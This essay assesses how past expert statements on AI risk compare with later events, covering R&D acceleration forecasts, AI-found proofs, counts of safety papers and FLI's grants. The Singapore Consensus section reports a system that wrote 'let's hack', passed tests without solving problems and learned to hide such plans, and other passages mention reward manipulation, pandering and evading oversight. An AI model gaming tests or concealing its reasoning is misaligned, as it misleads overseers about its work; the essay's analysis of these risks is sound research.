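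Anthropic had trouble even recognising the change. In its first version, in October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although METR agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. Zinner noted that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. People with the internal data disagree about whether the change had happened by July, so it is not surprising that a panel in 2009 could not say when it would.

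### Whether the speed-up will become an explosion

AI now does part of the work of designing better AI. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. It also wrote that no AI could yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that such an AI was not inevitable. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion requires AI to improve itself without people can therefore still say that one hasn't begun.

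Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the loop could soon run very fast. The argument starts from two sources of AI progress, greater computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four, and computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three units instead of one.

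Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, research output is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by computing power for experiments, so tripling output on the same computers takes nine times as much labour. Cotra put the required increase at roughly four to nine times, then raised it to about ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries sooner. If each new generation of models increases researchers' effective labour again, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

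Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The square-root formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computers. If an important experiment needs every chip a company owns for a month, even a thousand brilliant AI researchers can't get the result sooner. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is probably the most important evidence missing from the dispute.

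The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, drew the more dramatic conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They meant an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

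Lifland and colleagues' methods gave somewhat different dates. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line pointed to July or September 2027, and extending the gains that Anthropic's staff reported pointed to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's result, the median was February 2027, which is very early to conclude from one noisy estimate at one company. They acknowledged that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought these were unlikely to change the broad conclusion.

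Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. That date is not directly comparable with 2027, because automating AI research is a much smaller achievement than automating everything. Erdil's 20% before 2029 is more comparable with the other group's 35–65% before 2028.

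The disagreement is large, particularly as Erdil allowed an extra year. But even his numbers give a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years. Few people would advise a government to reassure the public about a danger of that size, as the 2009 panel did, unless they were very confident that the explosion would be harmless.

### Mathematics, upper limits and scaling

In 2015 Bart Selman thought there might be fundamental barriers to computers becoming great mathematicians. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of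 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

*The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, described another success, OpenAI's proof in October of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a slightly better approximate solution is extremely hard to compute. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

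These results make the Asilomar participants' rule against strong assumptions about upper limits look wise, since anyone who had assumed that AI would never do original mathematics would have planned badly. However, the rule could hardly have been proved wrong. If AI had stalled in 2018, the rule's supporters could still have said that they had only advised people to keep an open mind. The results also do not support the assumption that AI has no limits. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof at once, whereas a new drug needs years of trials.

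The 2025 AAAI panel deserves some credit for writing, in its chapter on reasoning, that language models produced plausible reasoning "with no guarantees" and that combining machine learning with formal methods held considerable promise. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis used almost exactly this combination. A language model found the argument, and a formal system guaranteed that it was correct.

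It is harder to judge whether the 76% of survey respondents who doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI were right. METR found that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up, which slightly supports their view because it suggests that better methods mattered a great deal. But computing power also kept growing, and nobody knows how much the new methods would have achieved without that growth. And if AI finds the missing methods itself, the need for new ideas will not delay AGI by much.

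### Why the 2009 panel did better on near-term problems

Milind Tambe's group raised the issues of malware and the need for explanations, and David Waltz's group raised the issue of machines that imitate feelings. Both groups foresaw what happened better than David McAllester's group, which dealt with the long term.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to work for the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The chairs' warning was right about who would attack and what they would want. But the chairs had expected the tool to be a virus that would gather information about its victim over time, and the hackers instead misused a general programming assistant.

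Waltz's group was also right to worry about machines that appear to care. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The panel assumed that such machines would have no real feelings. Most researchers would still agree about today's chatbots, but nobody has a test that could settle this.

The need for explanations appears to have grown. Among those who answered AAAI's 2025 questions on reasoning, 71.7% rated explainability and verifiability very important. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that as Claude does more of the company's work, staff may lose sight of some processes, which could become difficult for any person or group "to understand and control". Tambe's group had been thinking of people working with a single machine, but the problem now extends to how a whole company operates.

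One reason these groups did well is that they could reason from things that already existed. Computer worms and machine learning both existed in 2009, so one group only had to suppose that somebody would combine them. People had been confiding in chatbots since the 1960s. McAllester's group had no small-scale example of an intelligence explosion to study. It also began with the fears of the public and science-fiction writers, and spent much of its effort explaining why those fears were exaggerated. Asking how a particular system might go wrong is a better way to find dangers than checking whether such fears are justified.

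The near-term groups also had an easier task, because they mostly listed problems that might happen, and such a list is rarely wrong. Their list was still incomplete, as the interim report does not mention lost jobs, discrimination by automated systems or machine-made misinformation.

Even so, the difference was partly one of attitude. The chairs recommended preparing for AI-assisted crime before there was any evidence of it, but without evidence of an intelligence explosion, they recommended telling people it was unlikely. If they had recommended preparing for that too, the long-term part of their report would look almost as good today, even if they had known no more about the future.

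Splitting the panel into groups may also have obscured a danger that spanned two groups' subjects. The hacking incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 resembled the attacks Tambe's group had worried about, but no criminal had ordered them. They were small losses of control, which was McAllester's subject.

### Hindsight

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. It is fairer to judge the 2009 panel against what well-informed people expected shortly before the event. In August 2025, METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggested that AI might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade". In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed.

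Less than three months later, the forecasters sharply shortened their timelines. They took METR's assessment to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Mowshowitz reported that Ryan Greenblatt, who also studies the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If such people could be this wrong about the next few months, it is unreasonable to blame the 2009 panel for failing to foresee 2026. Mowshowitz was less forgiving of the forecasters, because six weeks before METR's report Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

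One member of the 2009 panel, McAllester, did foresee a good deal. His first milestone, easy conversation with computers, has arrived, and people now disagree about whether his second, the AI chain reaction, has begun. But the panel had 25 members, and singling him out also relies on hindsight, since nobody in 2009 could have known whose views would hold up best. The chairs could still have published his forecast next to the majority's.

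### Whether one event can refute a low probability

Nobody can check the 2009 panel's judgement the way they can check weather forecasts, because there will be at most one first intelligence explosion. A forecast of a 10% chance of rain may have been good even if it rains. It should rain on about one in ten such days, and after a few hundred forecasts anyone can check whether it does.

A single event can still change how much to trust a forecaster. Suppose a reader in 2009 had 90% confidence in the panel and the other 10% in a critic who saw a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2030. If the panel's probability was *p* and the explosion happens by then, the reader's confidence in the panel should become 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1 × 0.5).

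| What "low likelihood" meant | Confidence in the panel if there is an explosion by 2030 | Confidence if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 78% | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 95% |

An explosion would nearly destroy the panel's credibility if it had meant a chance of one in 10,000, but would hardly damage it if the panel had meant one in five. Because the chairs gave no number, their defenders could always claim afterwards that they had meant one in five. The table also shows that the absence of an explosion would be very weak evidence for either side, since both the panel and the critic thought that outcome quite possible.

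Even that small amount of evidence may become hard to interpret. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarised reports in late November that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model because of concerns about safety and self-improvement, and that OpenAI had joined its call for a slower pace. If companies do slow down and there is no explosion by 2030, the panel will seem to have been right, even though its scepticism rested on doubts about the technology and it did not predict that developers would hold back out of worry.

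## Whether the statements changed what researchers worked on

AI researchers later took up much of the research that the AAAI panel recommended in 2009 and that Stuart Russell and his co-authors recommended in 2015. The recommendations may have prompted this work, but anyone who built more capable AI would have run into many of the same problems, so the overlap is only weak evidence that the recommendations had an effect.

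### The recommended topics and later research

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model read each title and abstract, labelled 2,328 of the papers as AI safety research and sorted those into 17 areas. Some of these areas roughly match the earlier recommendations.

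| Recommended topic | Year | Closest areas of later research | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 2009, 2015 | Adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards | 783 |
| Explaining decisions | 2009 | Interpretability | 657 |
| Aligning AI with people's values | 2015 | Alignment training | 457 |
| Control of running systems | 2015 | Monitoring, control | 62 |
| Foundations of decision-making | 2015 | Agent foundations | 27 |
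| Verifying behaviour | 2009, 2015 | No area of its own | – |
| Handover between machines and people | 2009, 2015 | No area of its own | – |

The 2009 panel did well to ask for machines that can explain their reasoning. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, became the largest area, though its purpose has changed somewhat. The panel wanted machines to give their users reasons, but many researchers now look inside the machines because they cannot rely on those reasons.

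Verification and handover attracted less research, although both lists included them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) states that existing formal verification methods could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave. Handover matters most for machines such as driverless cars, but the researchers who now call their work AI safety mostly study language models. The table slightly understates both topics because the LessWrong analysis classifies reliability papers separately.

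The biggest omission was training on human feedback, the method that helped turn language models into usable assistants. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score that predicts which one they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Russell and colleagues had suggested a related idea in 2015, that a system might infer people's preferences by watching what they do, but they did not suggest asking people to compare outputs.

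The 2015 agenda did warn that such a method could go wrong, because a capable system might manipulate its own reward signal. Song and colleagues gave a mild example from practice, in which a chatbot that developers train to say things users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions. The agenda anticipated the problem better than the technology, since it mentions neural networks only in passing, though they soon became the main subject of safety research.

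Neither list included tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or ways to protect a model that anyone can download and modify. Both became pressing only after companies released very general models to the public.

The topics that grew most were the ones that language models made urgent or easy to study. Red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a system misbehave, grew quickly once millions of people could try to trick chatbots. Verification and handover did not grow along with the other topics, as they should have if the lists had determined what researchers worked on. This suggests that the technology influenced researchers more than the recommendations did, though the recommendations may still have influenced particular people.

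### FLI's 2015 grants

Funding is easier to trace than influence on researchers' ideas. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for a research programme. CSER (2015) announced the gift on 15 January, shortly after he had attended the conference in Puerto Rico. FLI set aside $6 million for a first round of grants and published the research agenda alongside its call for proposals. According to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought FLI would otherwise have to reject good proposals. It described the round as the first formal call for proposals in the field.

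Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that FLI had chosen 37 of almost 300 proposals. The grants averaged about $194,000 per project, usually over two or three years. Open Philanthropy later noted with some surprise that many three-year projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

The projects included work led by Manuela Veloso and Tom Dietterich, both members of the 2009 panel, on explaining AI systems' decisions and detecting anomalies. Others covered the economic effects of AI, human control of autonomous weapons, and how to align a superintelligence with human interests. A new research centre at Oxford and Cambridge received money to study policy.

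A year and a half after the projects began, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Russell led one of several projects on how AI systems could learn what people value. While he held the grant, his group at Berkeley published a mathematical model in which a person and a robot pursue the same goal but only the person knows what it is. The group later used a similar model to show that a system unsure of what its user wants can have a reason to let people switch it off.

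Another grant helped produce evidence about the statements themselves. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that FLI had given her group $49,310. With a smaller grant from Nick Bostrom's institute, this would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. AI Impacts ran its first survey of AI researchers in 2016. Though tiny by an AI company's standards, FLI's grant supported a group whose later surveys made it possible to check claims about what experts believe.

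The grants also involved two people who later helped develop training on human feedback. Paul Christiano led one of the funded projects, and Dario Amodei sat on the panel that reviewed the proposals. In 2017 they and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential paper in which they used people's comparisons of short video clips to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. Both were already interested in AI safety before FLI's grant round, so they might well have done this work without it.

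Open Philanthropy's review is the best evidence on what the grants achieved, although it is far from independent. Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the programme, FLI staff read the review before publication, and Daniel Dewey, whose opinions it reports, had helped FLI run the competition and co-written the agenda. Even so, some of its findings are unflattering, including that Open Philanthropy had become more worried that applicants would describe their existing work as AI safety without changing it.

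In 2015, Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning, which would soon become the most important kind of AI, was somewhat under-represented among the projects funded by the first grant programme for AI safety. FLI had advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets might have been one reason.

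The letter may also have influenced a much larger funder, the US National Science Foundation (NSF). According to Open Philanthropy, Hector Muñoz-Avila of the NSF contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether interest in FLI's programme had contributed to a US military programme on explainable AI, but said it had no specific information about a connection.

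### Counting safety papers

If a statement persuaded many researchers to change subject, the number of papers on safety should rise soon afterwards. The LessWrong analysis gives these figures for the three conferences:

| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
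| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Four years after the 2015 letter, nine safety papers appeared at these conferences. The letter had clearly not led large numbers of machine learning researchers to switch to safety. It may still have had a smaller effect, since the count leaves out workshops, other conferences and papers posted only online, where much of the early work appeared. The count also starts too late to show whether the number of papers rose between 2015 and 2018.

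The sharpest rise came in 2024. If the share had stayed at its 2023 level, the conferences would have accepted about 136 safety papers that year instead of 370. The timing fits the extinction statement of May 2023 well, since the statement came after the deadlines for all of the 2023 conferences and before those for the 2024 conferences. But it fits the release of ChatGPT almost as well. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and researchers who changed direction as a result would have needed some months to finish a paper.

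ChatGPT is more likely to have been the main cause. It gave thousands of researchers a system to experiment on and a practical reason to do so. The share also kept rising for two years after the jump, as companies released more capable models, whereas the effect of a one-sentence statement would probably have faded. But the statement could have contributed, for example by reassuring doctoral students that eminent people took the subject seriously.

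Private philanthropy and the AI companies' own safety teams explain only part of the growth in safety papers. Of the roughly 2,300 papers whose text was available, about 600 had a verified connection to a safety organisation or funder on the analysts' list, which included the leading companies. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a connection, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026. The analysts checked only certain organisations and parts of each paper, so they missed some connections, but most of the recent growth still seems to have come from researchers outside the organisations that had specialised in safety.

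This could have happened because language models made safety problems interesting to everyone, or because the statements made the subject respectable. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by asking the people who wrote the 2024 papers when and why they started working on safety.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, from a Georgetown University project that tracks technology, uses a much broader count. It estimates that researchers published about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, and that the annual number roughly quadrupled over that period. But safety articles made up only about 2% of AI research, the same share that ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* had given for 2017 to 2022, so by this measure safety research hardly gained on the rest of the field.

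The two counts differ partly because ETO includes subjects such as algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. ETO counts an article if its main subject is directly related to making AI systems do their intended job with minimal adverse side effects. The LessWrong analysts classify fairness separately. Their narrower definition is closer to the 2023 signatories' worries, while ETO's is closer to the 2009 panel's wide range of concerns. ETO's data also end just before the sharp rise in 2024.

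Either count could rise without much change in what researchers do. The LessWrong classifier used only titles and abstracts, so a researcher could get an ordinary robustness paper counted as safety research by adding a sentence about alignment to the abstract. Open Philanthropy's worry about relabelled grant proposals applies here too, and probably more strongly now that the subject is fashionable.

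### New conferences and the British institute

AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in 2018, after the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles. But AAAI already had a workshop on AI and ethics at its conference in January 2015, the month FLI released the letter. Russell and colleagues took the term "corrigible" from a paper presented there. AAAI also ran a special track on safe and robust AI in February 2023, before either of that year's well-known statements, and one on AI alignment in 2025. The statements may have encouraged these events, but AAAI's interest had been growing for years.

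The link is much better documented in Britain. Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement in full in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October 2023. He argued that when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He then announced an AI Safety Institute as part of his response, connecting a decision to an open letter more directly than most politicians do.

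The institute's history is more complicated than the speech suggests. On 24 April, five weeks before the statement, UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced funding for the body that later became the institute. Ministers spoke about safety, but their main aim was to help Britain build and adopt systems like ChatGPT, and they planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public services. The emphasis changed after the statement. On 18 June, UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research as a key focus for the coming months. The government renamed the body in September, and ministers told UK Parliament that the new name was meant to stress its work on risks from the most advanced models. It became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November.

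So the statement did not produce the money, but it may have helped change what the money was for. On 24 May, six days before the statement came out, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed "existential threats". That conversation could explain the change without the statement.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the meeting who said Sunak asked the three men why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration had not yet been published. Sunak may have seen it early, since the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was already collecting signatures, or the two people may have confused this meeting with a later conversation. If he had seen it, the statement was influencing the government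 before it became public.

The institute is the clearest example of a statement affecting researchers' daily work, though the statement's exact role is uncertain. By January 2025 the institute had hired prominent people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and tested 16 models, some before their release. Its staff checked whether models could help with biological or cyber attacks or escape their developers' control. TIME noted that the institute had not yet proved that its tests made AI safer, because it often did not publish the results or disclose whether companies had acted on them.

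ANSA (2023) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also cited the CAIS statement in her annual speech that September. She proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel, and Sunak made a similar proposal in October. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the British plan. The statement was short enough for both leaders to read out in a speech, but they could have wanted such a panel anyway, and politicians often quote experts to support decisions they have already made.

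### What would probably have happened without the 2015 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) credited its conference, open letters and grants with drawing many other groups into the field. Its *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) pointed out that White House reports on AI had cited the letters. The institute had reason to impress its donors, and a citation does not show that the US government did anything differently.

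Musk would probably have given the $10 million even without the letter, because he had attended the conference and was already an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. If there had been no conference, he might have given the money later or to someone else. The letter itself made the subject look respectable to academics who FLI hoped would apply for the money, and it gave NSF a reason to call Russell.

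Open Philanthropy thought that nine promising projects among the 37 would have been unlikely to happen without the grants. It thought eight others, by people in the effective altruism movement, would have been somewhat likely to go ahead in a similar form. It also expected that at least some of the six policy projects would have gone ahead some other way.

If *p* is the chance that a project would have happened anyway, the expected number of extra projects is the sum of 1 − *p* over all 37. If *p* is 20% for the nine, 60% for the eight and 50% for the other 20, the grants produced about 20 extra projects (7.2 + 3.2 + 10). Changing the 50% to 30% or 70% gives about 24 or 16. These probabilities are guesses, and Open Philanthropy had low confidence in its own judgements, but it seems reasonable to credit the programme with about half of the work it paid for.

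Other money would probably have arrived before long. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015 and became a much more important funder of the field than FLI. The LessWrong analysis includes 120 papers that acknowledged Open Philanthropy's support, compared with eight for FLI. This comparison somewhat understates FLI's role, because most of its 2015 grants had ended before the period the analysis covers. The two funders' histories are also connected, since GiveWell, which ran Open Philanthropy at the time, had paused its inquiry into AI risk to attend the Puerto Rico conference.

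The conference may therefore have helped bring in the larger funder, which would make it more important than its own grants suggest. But Open Philanthropy's staff already had close ties to people who worried about AI. One had run Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute and another had worked at Bostrom's. Open Philanthropy would very likely have taken up the subject without the Puerto Rico meeting, though perhaps a year or two later.

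The letter also did not create the companies' interest in safety. DeepMind's founders helped to organise the conference, so they were concerned about safety before it took place. If deep learning had stalled in 2015, the letter would probably have led to a few dozen papers and little else. Even without the letter, ChatGPT would most likely have created a large field of AI safety by 2026. FLI may have increased the number of people who had experience of the subject when ChatGPT arrived. The field published only nine papers at the main conferences in 2019, so an extra 20 projects could have made a noticeable difference.

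### The Singapore Consensus

Russell and Max Tegmark, two of the three people who wrote the 2015 agenda, helped to write another ten years later. They sat on the eight-member committee behind the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, along with Yoshua Bengio, Dawn Song of Berkeley and academics from China, Singapore and Canada. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as government officials and researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

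The older agenda is easy to recognise in the new one. Song and colleagues again distinguished checking that a system meets its specification from asking "did I build the right system?" They also reused a 1990s remark by Dan Weld and Oren Etzioni, quoted by Russell and colleagues in 2015, that society will reject autonomous agents unless there is a credible way to make them safe. They recommended research on systems that work out what a user wants while remaining uncertain about it, an approach Russell's group had developed with help from FLI's grant.

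The scope changed more than the vocabulary. The 2015 agenda covered jobs, law, autonomous weapons and driverless cars. Song and colleagues left out policy and focused on technical work on general-purpose AI, which they divided into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. They gave much more space to problems that had barely existed in 2015, such as models whose safeguards anyone can remove with a little extra training.

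Later writers could cite experiments, whereas Russell and colleagues had mostly cited arguments. In one case, an AI system assigned programming problems wrote "let's hack" and found ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it to stop making such plans, it learned to hide them. Russell and colleagues had predicted in 2015 that systems would manipulate their rewards, but they had no example this clear.

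The consensus that Song and colleagues claimed in their title was about what to study, which is much easier to agree on than how worried to be. They repeated the International AI Safety Report's finding that experts disagree about the likelihood of losing control, and cited the 2023 extinction statement as an example of one view.

Even that agreement was loosely defined. The committee wrote a draft, circulated it to everyone at the conference and revised it several times in response to written and spoken comments. Song and colleagues described the result as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", but they reported no vote or agreement threshold, and the published text does not show how many participants objected to any given paragraph.

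The committee largely recorded existing priorities. It drew the draft from the International AI Safety Report and from research agendas that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British institute and others had already published, so researchers at these organisations could find their current projects in the new document. Song and colleagues listed dozens of research directions but did not rank them or suggest how to divide a budget, so a funder could have used the list to justify almost any grant in the field.

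Their most useful addition was to identify research that competitors could share. They compared AI companies with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but exchange safety information because a crash hurts both. For example, they suggested that a company might warn its rivals if it found that a new system posed a global risk of criminal misuse, so that the rivals could prepare. A company setting its own agenda had little reason to include this kind of research, and identifying it depended on rival companies and countries meeting.

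The organisers met again in May 2026 and in July published an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which came closer to setting priorities. It identified three critical areas: the growing misuse of AI, models that anyone can download, and systems that can evade oversight. It also added a section on helping society withstand failures and attacks, and a companion report on AI agents. In each case it cited developments from the previous year, so the update mostly responded to events that researchers already knew about.

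Bengio and colleagues also wrote that "many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods", and that developers needed stronger incentives to use them. Changing what researchers studied would have done less to prevent those incidents than getting companies to use the methods already available.
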